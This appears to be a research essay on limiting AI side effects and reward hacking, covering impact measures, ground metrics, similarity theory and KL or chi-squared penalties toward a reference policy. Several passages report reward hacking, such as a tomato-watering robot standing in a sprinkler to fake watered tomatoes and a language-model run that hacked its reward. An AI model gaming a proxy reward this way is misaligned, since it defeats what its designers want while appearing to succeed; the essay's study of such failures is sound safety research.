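Without a penalty, the robot would have used the counter. As a designer raises the penalty's weight as a precaution, the robot first breaks the cup, and leaves it alone only at higher weights. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, raised the same worry about impact measures, which is that adding a slightly wrong one can make a system's goals worse.

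So a poor metric can still protect people if the limit is tight enough, but this does not show that we can get useful new behaviour without knowing what matters. The argument then depends on premise 3, and on whether facts about similarity or the environment could supply the right ratios.

### Two measures of impact

The closest existing dispute is about impact measures. Their designers also wanted to prevent harm without describing human values, and critics doubted that this was possible. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) explains the two most prominent proposals.

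Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. It compares the actual state $s$ with the state $s'$ that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. Let $R(s;x)$ be a number between zero and one that says how easily the agent can get from $s$ to another state $x$, with zero meaning that it cannot get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$:

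$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a robot is in a room with a vase that is either whole or broken and a receipt that is either whole or torn, which gives four possible states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 0.5 if we ignore the number of steps needed to reach a state. The robot receives this penalty without being told that people like vases. But it receives the same penalty for tearing up the receipt, even if the receipt is worthless.

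Alex Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which looks at goals instead of states. It takes a set of reward functions $r$ and asks how much an action $a$ would change the agent's ability to earn each of them, compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\sum_{r}\big|Q_r(s,a)-Q_r(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_r$ is the expected total of reward $r$ if the agent takes the action and then pursues $r$ as well as it can. The reward functions need not resemble anything people want. A robot that seized a power station would become better able to reach many different goals, so its penalty would be large whichever goals the designer had put into the set.

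### Turner's requirement of value-agnosticism

In September 2018 Turner published a list of properties that a good impact measure should have. One was that the measure should be value-agnostic, meaning it should not depend on information about human goals. The share of states an agent can still reach would qualify, unlike a neural network trained to estimate how much bad change has occurred.

Turner's main reason was that impact measures are most useful when attempts to teach an AI system human values fail. A measure that relies on the same attempt can fail with it. Designers therefore have a reason to keep value knowledge out of the measure entirely, rather than just reduce it. The same applies to a ground metric. If the people whose ratings trained a reward model never considered gas leaks, a metric based on their ratings may also place a gas leak close to normal operation.

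However, this argument supports using independent sources of knowledge about what matters as much as it supports using none. A designer could ask a fire inspector to help set the distances and leave the reward model to the people who rate the robot's work. Both groups could still overlook the same danger, but this would be less likely than if one group did both jobs.

### Shah's three requirements

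Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a value-agnostic measure could do what people wanted from it. In a comment on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he wrote that three requirements are hard to satisfy together:

- Objectivity: the measure does not depend on values.
- Safety: it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- Usefulness, which Shah first called non-trivialness: the AI system can still do some useful things.

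Shah thought that Turner's list neglected usefulness. He pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on anything other than doing nothing would leave the agent idle, yet would satisfy every item on the list except that the measure should be a natural concept.

Shah also gave the example of designing a robot to care for elderly people. This task might cause trouble because a good design could teach people something about building dangerous AI systems. Shah suspected that Turner's measure would either rule out the task or, if the designer loosened the measure, allow some other plan that led to catastrophe. He said he had no proof of the general claim and that others need not be convinced by his argument.

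Turner urged caution about claims that cover all possible measures, because it is easy to mistake something nobody has yet worked out for something impossible. Shah then took the more modest position that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why the argument does not apply to it. This seems reasonable, and it does not require proof that all such measures must fail.

Turner and Shah also disagreed about what counts as depending on values. Turner expected people to switch off an agent whose actions they disliked. Since an agent that is off can achieve little, his measure would discourage those actions without any description of values. Shah replied that the more the measure relied on people's approval, the less value-agnostic it was. Both points seem right. The designer may not have to supply knowledge of values, but the measure still gets it from the people who watch the agent, and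 only for harms they notice in time.

In August 2019, Turner commented on Barnett's post that his own list should no longer guide the research, although "Rohin's three are about right". This endorsed Rohin Shah's requirements as goals, but not necessarily the claim that they conflict. Turner now preferred to ask which designs would stop an agent from making people's goals harder to achieve or from becoming too powerful to correct.

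### Krakovna's agreement

Krakovna accepted Shah's claim more directly. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably could not be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a great deal if it is some special kind. The robot's movement is the same in both cases, so the measure needs some information about what people want.

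Krakovna thought the work was worth continuing despite this. She described work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment. In her view, people's values are complicated, but a general rule such as "have little impact" might be easier to convey and could still prevent catastrophes. Designers could draw on human preferences when choosing the features that describe a state, or give some reachable states more weight than others. In the room with the vase and the receipt, they could give more weight to states with a whole vase.

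She was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general. One possible advantage was that people could inspect the part of the reward for having little impact separately from the rest. In a 2019 forum discussion, she had already said that value-agnosticism was not very important in itself and that designing an impact measure only had to be easier than learning values in general. A broad sample of things people care about might be enough.

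Daniel Filan, who interviewed her for AXRP, had been more pessimistic in the same forum discussion, though he called his view an impression rather than a settled belief. He expected that an impact measure would work only if it described the world in nearly the same terms that people use to judge it. Getting those terms right might take about as much human input as learning values, and a designer who had that input could teach the system values and drop the measure. This is the strong conclusion applied to impact measures, and it depends on the same extra premise about how much value knowledge is required.

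### Doing only small things

One reply to such arguments is that building an AI system that does only small things should not require a full account of values. A definition that doesn't mention what people dislike might make the system avoid those things anyway, even though avoiding all of them sounds as if it would require such an account. Turner attempts a definition of this kind by focusing on power.

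The reply works well against the strong conclusion but less well against the weak one, because "small" also needs a measure. If a cup falls 40 cm and breaks, the change is small in distance but large for its owner. If a change counts as small when it barely affects the agent's power, breaking the cup may count as small too. Turner's definition could then rule out taking over a power station but still allow a robot to break the cup.

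Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, saw this as a limit on what the method could achieve. If Turner's measure prevents only catastrophic side effects, people cannot safely use the system for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better product, because it could still cause lesser harms. They would have to reserve it for tasks important enough to justify those harms.

Before finishing *Reframing Impact*, his later series of posts, Turner wrote that he suspected a different trade-off, though with low confidence. Designers might have to choose two of three things: large effects, no need for a ready-made description of the world, and few or no assumptions about values. A system with small good effects might need neither the description nor assumptions about values. One that did a great deal of good without causing catastrophes might need the description, but little information about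 what people prefer. If he is right, a designer could learn which objects and features are important without learning how people rank every outcome, and the extra premise would be false.

### From impact measures to ground metrics

Shah's three requirements apply almost unchanged to the kitchen. Suppose the counter is 100 cm from the shelf, and the designer either keeps the broken cup at 40 cm or places it 100 metres away.

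| Distance to broken cup | Limit | Highest probability of using the counter | Highest probability of breaking the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40 cm | 100 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 100 m | 100 cm | 100% | 1% |

In the top row, the metric is objective and the limit is safe, but the robot can do nothing new. In the middle row, the robot is free to be useful or harmful. In the bottom row, the robot is useful and fairly safe, but the metric reflects how bad a broken cup is. The three requirements may not always conflict, since a value-free fact might put the broken cup at 100 metres, but a proponent of such a fact would have to explain how it does so.

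The problem of the special water also carries over. A metric based only on where the water goes assigns both spills the same distance. Barnett singles out Vaniver's doubts about separating impact from the rest of alignment, but Vaniver also drew a constructive lesson from such cases. A designer could ask people how different two situations are instead of which one is better. The answers would amount to a ground metric.

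An impact measure usually compares an agent with one that does nothing, so any useful work tends to increase the penalty. The Wasserstein distance instead compares the new policy with a reference policy that may already be useful. If the reference policy is that of engineers who design robots for elderly people, designing such a robot need not increase the distance. Safety and usefulness therefore conflict less, unless the designer wants the system to outperform the engineers or do something they never did.

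Wasserstein distances also handle unpredictable effects better than measures that compare the world in detail with what would otherwise have happened. Filan asked Krakovna about a butterfly whose wings change the weather a year later. The physical change is enormous, but nobody would want to penalise it as they would an AI system that deliberately sent a hurricane into a major city. A detailed comparison has trouble telling these cases apart, whereas a Wasserstein distance compares probabilities. If the chance of a hurricane in the city is 1% under both policies, the distance for that outcome is zero, even if the hurricane would come in different years. If a system raises the chance to 50%, the distance increases.

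How much the Wasserstein distance increases still depends on the ground metric. If that metric is distance in kilometres, shifting a hurricane 100 km from the open sea onto a city counts the same as shifting it 100 km over open water. Comparing distributions removes many irrelevant differences, but it doesn't determine how much the remaining ones matter.

One of Turner's arguments for value-agnosticism does not apply to ground metrics. He pointed out that a reliable measure of bad change would solve the alignment problem, because a system could pursue good outcomes by minimising that measure. This requires the measure to distinguish better from worse. A ground metric assigns the same distance to breaking a cup and mending it, and a system that only minimised its Wasserstein distance from the reference policy would copy that policy. A metric can therefore contain knowledge of what matters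 without giving the system a goal, though someone who could set every distance correctly might know enough to specify a goal.

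## Whether facts alone can settle how similar two states are

If some fact that involves no knowledge of values showed that a broken cup is very different from a whole one, a designer could put the two far apart without judging how bad the breakage is. According to the argument above, no such fact exists. The most natural candidate is similarity, since two states seem close if they share many properties, and which properties they have seems to be a matter of fact.

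### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting the properties two things share cannot measure how similar they are if every property counts equally. The philosopher Ben Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*

Suppose a description of a cup covers only whether it is on the shelf and whether it is whole, which gives four possible states. A property is anything one can say about the cup by combining these two facts with "and", "or" and "not". Phrases that are true in exactly the same states, such as "whole" and "not broken", count as one property. Each property then corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, so four states give $2^4=16$ properties.

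The table compares a whole cup on the shelf with each of the other three states.

| Other state | Properties it shares with the whole cup on the shelf |
|---|---|
| Whole, off the shelf | Whole; whole or on the shelf; whole or off the shelf; true in every state |
| Broken, on the shelf | On the shelf; on the shelf or whole; on the shelf or broken; true in every state |
| Broken, off the shelf | Whole on the shelf or broken off it; on the shelf or broken; whole or off the shelf; true in every state |

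Each pair shares four properties, even the pair that differs in both position and condition. The general proof takes $n$ states and any two of them, $x$ and $y$. They share a property if its set contains both. Each of the other $n-2$ states can be in the set or not, so there are

$$2^{n-2}$$

such sets, whichever two states one picks. By the same reasoning, $2^{n-2}$ properties belong to $x$ but not $y$, and as many to $y$ but not $x$. If the description also covers whether the cup is white or blue, there are eight states and 256 properties. Any two states share 64 properties and differ on 128.

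Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because the theorem implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. The proof needs extra assumptions if there are infinitely many properties, but a robot's description of a kitchen has only finitely many.

If the designer defines the ground distance between two states as the number of properties on which they differ, every pair of different states is equally far apart. The Wasserstein distance is then a constant multiple of total variation, and moving the cup counts as much as breaking it.

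### Two vocabularies for one cup

To get unequal distances, the designer has to give some properties more weight than others. If $w_A\ge 0$ is the weight of property $A$, the distance becomes

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{A} w_A\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{exactly one of } x \text{ and } y \text{ has } A\}.$$

Even distances in centimetres contain such weights. The earlier distances between the cup on the shelf, the cup on the counter and the broken cup result from weights of 83.9 for being on the counter, 23.9 for being broken and 16.1 for being on the shelf. A designer who measures in centimetres therefore gives being on the counter 3.5 times the weight of being broken, probably without thinking about it.

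Whether a property counts as basic or as a combination of others depends on the words the designer starts with. Few people would accept "whole and on the shelf, or broken and off it" as a respect in which two cups are alike, so it seems reasonable to give such combinations no weight and count only position, colour and intactness. But someone who grew up with the word "matched" for cups that fit this description could describe every state by position, colour and matchedness, and would define "whole" as "matched and on the shelf, or unmatched and off it". Both vocabularies describe the same facts, but they give different distances from a whole white cup on the shelf to some other states.

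| What counts | Moved off the shelf | Painted blue | Broken off the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 properties equally | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Position, colour and intactness equally | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Position, colour and matchedness equally | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Position and colour 1 each, intactness 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The word "matched" resembles "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

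One can tell whether a cup is whole by examining it, without knowing where it is. This is a decent value-free reason to prefer "whole" to "matched", and it supports choosing the second row, where the broken cup is further away than the moved one. But the broken cup is only twice as far, and no further than a cup that someone has moved and painted. A limit of 1, which lets the robot move the cup every time, would let it break the cup in half of all cases, for an expected loss of 300 minutes. To keep that loss to 6 minutes, the designer needs the last row, and the number 99 comes from how much the owner loses.

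### Goodman on naming the respects

Goodman made the more general case against similarity in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", cited here in its French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He tries several definitions. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything. If they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties fails because every pair of things shares the same number, which he shows by counting the classes to which things belong. Weighing shared properties by importance makes the results depend on the context and on the interests of whoever makes the comparison.

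His example is luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each would group the bags differently without being wrong.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also requires a frame of reference. But a statement about motion is still informative after someone specifies the frame, whereas the word "similar" becomes superfluous once someone specifies how two things are similar. Saying that two cups are similar in being whole just means that both are whole. Likewise, once the designer of a ground metric has listed the properties and their weights, the distances follow, and calling them degrees of similarity gives no further reason to accept the weights.

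The weights still don't have to express values. Goodman describes three glasses, one with water, one with hydrochloric acid and one with water dyed red. The first two are most alike in colour, but the first and third are most alike to someone thirsty. A chemist with no wish to drink could also group the first and third, by composition, so a value-free property can give the same grouping as the thirsty person's interest. Composition doesn't reliably match that interest, however. Water with a few milligrams of a strong poison is closer in composition to pure water than lemonade is, but a thirsty person would be better off with the lemonade.

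### Comparison as a source of respects

In *Respects for Similarity*, the psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue that similarity is flexible but not arbitrary. In their view, people work out which respects matter as they compare things, and they do so in regular ways.

In one of their experiments, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. In most pairs, one drawing was ambiguous. For example, one had a warped right edge that could be seen as forming either three prongs or four. Students tended to see as many prongs in it as the drawing beside it clearly had. For each ambiguous drawing, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the drawing beside it, while 4.86 fitted the alternative drawing, which the student had not been shown.

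Similarity judgments also depend on what other options are in view. Medin and colleagues describe a study in which Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland drew attention to the division between communist countries and democracies, while Norway drew attention to geography. In one of their own experiments, Medin and colleagues found that students rated the similarity of black and white at 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 9, but at 4.0 when they compared black with red at the same time.

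These results are a reply to Goodman's claim that nobody can know what "similar" means until someone names the respect in which two things are similar. People usually understand each other because the same comparison suggests the same respects to most of them. Medin and colleagues also point out that people combine many properties into one judgment, which makes similarity useful for guessing properties they have not seen. For example, an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake is worth avoiding because it may also be venomous.

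But a ground metric needs one fixed number for each pair of states, regardless of what other options are present. Suppose people are asked whether a broken white cup or a whole blue one is more similar to a whole white one. If Tversky's effect carries over to cups, adding a second whole blue cup to the options would draw attention to colour, so the breakage would count for less and more people would choose the broken cup. To get a single number, the designer has to choose a context. Intactness would matter most if people compared the cups as things to drink from, while colour might matter most if they compared them as decoration for a blue kitchen.

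Medin and colleagues suggest that human perception and thought evolved so that similarity roughly tracks what matters to people's needs and goals. That would explain why the snake's appearance is a useful warning. It also means that a metric based on people's sense of similarity may place some harms far away, because that sense already contains knowledge of what people value. What people find similar is a fact about them, but a designer who uses that fact still depends on knowledge of what matters to them and is obtaining it through their similarity judgments.

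### Properties that make for real likeness

Some philosophers answer the ugly duckling theorem by arguing that most of the 256 properties do not exist. On this view, a phrase such as "on the shelf or broken" does not name a real property, and things resemble each other by sharing the few properties that are real. If science could discover which properties are real, it might also discover a ground metric.

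Blumson argues that several versions of this view still make all pairs equally similar. The most influential comes from David Armstrong, who accepted combinations with "and" as real properties if something has them, but rejected those with "or" and "not". Suppose that being white and being whole are both real properties. A cup that is white and whole has a third real property, being both. But being white is the same as being either white or both white and whole, which combines two real properties with "or". So being white is not a real property, and the same argument rules out being whole. Each cup is left with at most one real property, and two different cups have none in common.

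Another version relies on fundamental physics. David Lewis thought that physics was compiling a short list of basic properties, such as the mass and charge of particles. Blumson objects that ordinary things do not typically resemble each other in these respects. This matters for harm because the cup's particles have the same masses and charges before and after it breaks. Whether the cup is intact would have to depend on how the particles are arranged, and philosophers disagree about which arrangements count as real properties.

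Blumson's own solution keeps all the properties but weights each by one minus its "peculiarity", a number between zero and one. A property that everything has gets a peculiarity of one. If two properties exclude each other, the peculiarity of having either is at least the sum of their separate peculiarities. "White and whole" therefore weighs at least as much as "white", and "white or whole" at most as much. This fits the intuition that sharing a specific combination makes things more alike than sharing a vague alternative.

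These rules allow some pairs of states to be more similar than others, but they make a safe metric hard to build. Every cup is either whole or broken, so the peculiarities of these two properties add up to at most one, and their weights add up to between one and two. The same is true of every other property and its opposite. Any two of the eight states differ on exactly 64 such pairs, so the total weight of their differences is always between 64 and 128. If the designer uses this total as the ground distance, no distance can be more than twice another, but the cup requires a factor of 100.

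A designer who dropped Blumson's rules and set the weights freely would need another reason for each weight. Blumson leaves open whether weights reflect how important a property is to someone, as Goodman thought, or how natural it is, as Lewis thought. Weighting properties by their importance to people would again require knowing what they value. Naturalness might be an objective fact, but a property can be natural without mattering much to anyone, and being safe to drink from is probably not one of a cup's most natural properties.

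### Weights from prediction and physics

Prediction gives the designer a better value-free reason for choosing weights. Quine (1969) observes that people expect the next emerald to be green instead of grue because green things seem more alike, although he doubted that the general notion of similarity had a place in science. Goodman suspected that the practice of prediction may also help determine what people count as similar. One can draw many curves through any set of past measurements, and every possible next measurement lies on one of them. Every forecast therefore resembles the past in some way, so similarity alone cannot determine which forecast to make.

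A designer can search for the weights that best predict new cases from known ones, then test them on cases left out of the search. This requires no judgment about what is good or bad. Weights can therefore express an interest other than people's welfare, such as accurate prediction, so the ugly duckling theorem does not show that every metric contains value knowledge.

However, the weights will depend on what the designer wants to predict. Position matters most for predicting where the cup will be in a minute, and colour hardly matters. Colour matters a lot for predicting the next image from the robot's camera, but a crack on the far side of the cup does not. Intactness matters most for predicting whether the cup will hold tea. Each question has a factual answer, and the designer can use data to find the weights that answer it best, but not to decide which question to ask. The question about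 tea puts a broken cup far from a whole one, and the designer would choose it because people drink from cups. Trying to predict everything at once does not remove the choice, since the designer then has to decide how much an error about colour counts compared with an error about leaks.

The designer could also take a measure of difference from physics, such as the difference in energy between two states. Carrying a 300-gram cup to a counter at the same height leaves its gravitational energy unchanged, while dropping it 40 cm releases about 1.2 joules, so by this measure breaking the cup leads further from the original state than moving it does. But warming a quarter of a litre of tea by one degree takes about 1,050 joules, nearly 900 times as much. A limit that lets the robot warm the tea every time would therefore also let it break the cup every time.

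A value-free metric could, by luck, place every serious harm far from normal operation, as measuring noise did for the broken cup. But neither physics nor good prediction guarantees this. To check it, the designer would have to list the harmful changes, which requires knowledge of values.

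## Whether KL and other divergences avoid the choice

Choosing a ground metric requires judging what matters, but a designer could instead use a measure that has no ground metric. KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and total variation depend only on the probabilities of each outcome under the two policies, so nobody has to decide how far a broken cup is from a whole one. The argument about choosing a metric seems not to apply to these measures.

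### Total variation as a Wasserstein distance

This reply fails for total variation, which is $W_1$ with one particular ground metric. Suppose any two different outcomes are at distance one. The cost of a transport plan is then the amount of probability it moves. At each outcome $x$, the most that can stay in place is the smaller of $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, so the cheapest plan moves

$$1-\sum_x\min\big(P(x),Q(x)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

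which is the total variation distance.

In *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup consider total variation too strong a measure because it assigns the maximum distance of one to any two different fixed outcomes, even when they are nearly identical.

Setting all distances equal also affects how strict the limit has to be, because $L$ in the guarantee for Lipschitz utility functions becomes the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes. If the worst outcome is a broken cup, a loss of 600 minutes, a designer who accepts an expected loss of 6 minutes can set the limit at 1%. The robot can then put the cup on the counter in 1% of cases, compared with 0.4% when distance is measured in centimetres, so equal distances work slightly better here. But if the robot could also start a fire that would lose 6 million minutes,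 the limit has to be one in a million, even for putting the cup on the counter. The designer needs to know only one fact about values, the size of the worst loss, but the limit then restricts harmless changes as tightly as catastrophic ones.

KL and chi-squared divergence are better candidates for avoiding the choice of ground metric. A theorem by Sriperumbudur and colleagues about integral probability metrics implies that neither equals $W_1$ for any ground metric.

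### Relabelling and merging outcomes

KL divergence does not change if we rename the outcomes one-to-one, for example by swapping the labels "on the counter" and "broken" for both policies.

However, KL can change when we merge two outcomes into one. Suppose the reference policy leaves the cup on the shelf in 90% of cases, puts it on the counter in 9% and breaks it in 1%. A new policy swaps the last two probabilities, so it puts the cup on the counter in 1% of cases and breaks it in 9%. The KL divergence is $0.08\log 9\approx0.18$. If the robot's log only records whether the cup is still on the shelf, both policies give the same distribution over log entries and the divergence is zero.

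In general, merging outcomes $a$ and $b$ can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, because

$$P_a\log\frac{P_a}{Q_a}+P_b\log\frac{P_b}{Q_b}\;\ge\;(P_a+P_b)\log\frac{P_a+P_b}{Q_a+Q_b}.$$

The two sides are equal only if the new policy scales both probabilities by the same factor. The inequality follows from the convexity of $t\log t$, and the same reasoning applies to every f-divergence.

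Recording everything doesn't avoid this, because the KL divergence can then be larger for a trivial change than for a harmful one. Suppose the log also includes which way the cup's handle points. The reference policy leaves it pointing left in 99% of cases, and an otherwise identical policy leaves it pointing right in 99%. The KL divergence between them is about 4.5, which is 25 times the divergence for breaking nine times as many cups. A limit of 0.2 would therefore rule out turning the handle while allowing the extra breakages.

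The designer therefore still has to decide which differences to record. This takes less knowledge than setting a ground metric, because the designer only has to include or exclude each difference, without deciding how large it is. For language models, the vocabulary determines which differences are recorded, since two answers count as different whenever their tokens differ. That rule requires no value judgment, but it can make a harmless change of wording count as much as a dangerous change of advice.

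### Squared distance inside Gaussian policies

A metric can also enter through the kind of policy the designer trains. Many robot policies choose an average action and add Gaussian noise to it. If the noise has a fixed size, KL reduces to a multiple of squared Euclidean distance, as in the exception that Park and colleagues noted, and a short calculation shows why. Take two such policies with average actions $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $k$ directions. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at an action $a$ is

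$$\log\frac{p_1(a)}{p_2(a)}=\frac{\|a-m_2\|^2-\|a-m_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

KL is the average of this expression over actions from the first policy. These actions have an average squared distance of $k\sigma^2$ from $m_1$ and $k\sigma^2+\|m_1-m_2\|^2$ from $m_2$. The terms $k\sigma^2$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|m_1-m_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

KL now has the same weakness as Euclidean distance in the example of the car and the pedestrian, where the reference policy braked at 0.8 and braking at 0.7 was more dangerous than braking at 1.0. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and we ignore the pedal's limits, the KL divergence is 0.5 for the weaker braking and 2 for the stronger, so the safer policy gets four times the penalty.

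The designer could instead add the noise to the planned stopping distance, which is inversely proportional to the braking force. The safer policy would then incur only about twice the penalty. The penalty changes even though relabelling leaves KL unchanged, because noise that is Gaussian in stopping distance is not Gaussian in force. A designer who picks the units and size of the noise is picking a ground metric, probably without meaning to. Language models avoid this problem because they give each token its own probability.

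### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues make the strongest case for doing without a ground metric. They assume that the proxy reward was a reasonable choice for the behaviour its designers had in mind, and they derive a guarantee from this assumption.

Let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward and $R$ the true reward. Each has an average and a standard deviation, $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised rewards $\tilde Z$ and $Z$. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* if

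$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\tilde Z\,Z\big]=r>0.$$

This condition only concerns what the reference policy does. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the new policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits, then

$$\frac{\Delta J(R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta J(\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

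Here $\Delta J$ is how much more of a given reward the new policy earns than the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence compares their occupancy measures.

In the proof, the standardised proxy equals $r$ times the standardised true reward plus an error. Under the reference policy, the error has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of any function by at most the function's standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the gain in proxy reward can come from the error, and the rest must come from a gain in true reward.

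Suppose $r=0.8$ and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1.44, the true reward rises by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. A designer who knows $r$ can therefore tell when to stop training without knowing which outcomes are good or how far apart they are.

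The inequality used in the proof also shows that a chi-squared limit allows a large loss if utility varies a lot under the reference policy. The loss that a Wasserstein limit allows depends instead on how quickly utility changes with ground distance.

### Lockdowns and tomatoes

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments: the traffic and diabetes simulators, the language model, a pandemic simulator, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In the tomato grid, the robot can stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered and earns a high proxy reward but no true reward. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone made the true reward fall below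 the reference policy's.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in the two environments not described earlier, at the best penalty weight.

| Training | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −11.17 | 9.17 |
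| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states visited | −10.68 | 9.07 |
| KL penalty on states visited | −10.24 | 7.07 |
| True reward | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Penalties on occupancy measures work better than penalties on actions in both environments. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is less consistent, since KL gives the best result in the pandemic environment.

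The penalties on states alone do not distinguish between actions a policy might take in the same state. This helped in the pandemic simulator but did harm in the traffic simulator, where the chi-squared penalty on states alone gave a true reward of −2,180, compared with −1,150 when the record included actions. What a designer records can therefore matter as much as which divergence they choose.

For language models, penalising actions and penalising occupancy measures are equivalent under KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train models that use tools or hold long conversations. In the language model tests, chi-squared was more reliable than KL. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with the reference model's, the trained model won 52% to 54% of comparisons in all five runs with chi-squared.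 With KL, it won 12% to 54%, because one run hacked the reward.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. With both rewards standardised, the gain in the worst case is

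$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde Z]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde Z]^2}.$$

In the example with $r=0.8$ and a divergence of 1.44, this guarantees a gain of 0.40 standard deviations, a little more than the 0.35 from the earlier bound.

In their experiments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original and stayed competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from measuring the divergence more accurately. Nobody can compute the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures directly in large environments, so both methods train a network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The original method trained this network too little, and Liu and colleagues found that its policy sometimes visited states and actions that the reference policy never does, for which the penalty should have been infinite. The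 measured divergence leaves out differences that the network has not learned to detect, just as it leaves out differences that nobody recorded.

They also tried a version in which the designer lists the features that may affect the true reward, leaving only the weights unknown. This helped when the list was complete. When the true reward depended on unlisted features, this version lost its advantage, while the method without a list performed almost as well as before. Knowing which features matter is value knowledge, and a designer who has only part of it can do worse with a list than without one.

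### How anyone would know the correlation

The guarantee depends on $r$, which measures how well the proxy matches what people want. If the designer learns the reward from human ratings, $r$ is at least one minus the average squared error divided by the true reward's variance. The knowledge of values then comes from the raters.

Without such data, the designer has to guess. Liu and colleagues write that they currently have no principled way to choose the correlation $r$. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 in the traffic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the penalty's weight. In their theory, this weight is $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the weight that worked best in the same simulator would correspond to a correlation of 0.98. At a quarter of that weight, the policy hacked the reward almost as badly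 as it did without a penalty.

Rare catastrophes make the correlation $r$ especially hard to estimate. Suppose a proxy for the kitchen robot matches the true loss perfectly in ordinary runs, where the loss has a standard deviation of 1 minute. The reference policy also starts a fire once in a million runs, which adds 6 million minutes to the loss, and the proxy ignores fires. The fires raise the standard deviation of the true loss to about 6,000 minutes and lower the correlation to about 1 in 6,000. A designer who checks a thousand runs will probably see no fire and conclude that the correlation is one. To avoid this mistake, the designer would have to know about the fires and roughly how bad they are, and choosing a good ground metric requires the same knowledge.

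### Heavy-tailed errors

KL has another weakness that does not depend on a ground metric. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

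Suppose the reference policy produces an error of at least $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy does so with probability $10/t$. The new policy's errors add at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever $t$ is.

| Size of error $t$ | Probability under the new policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

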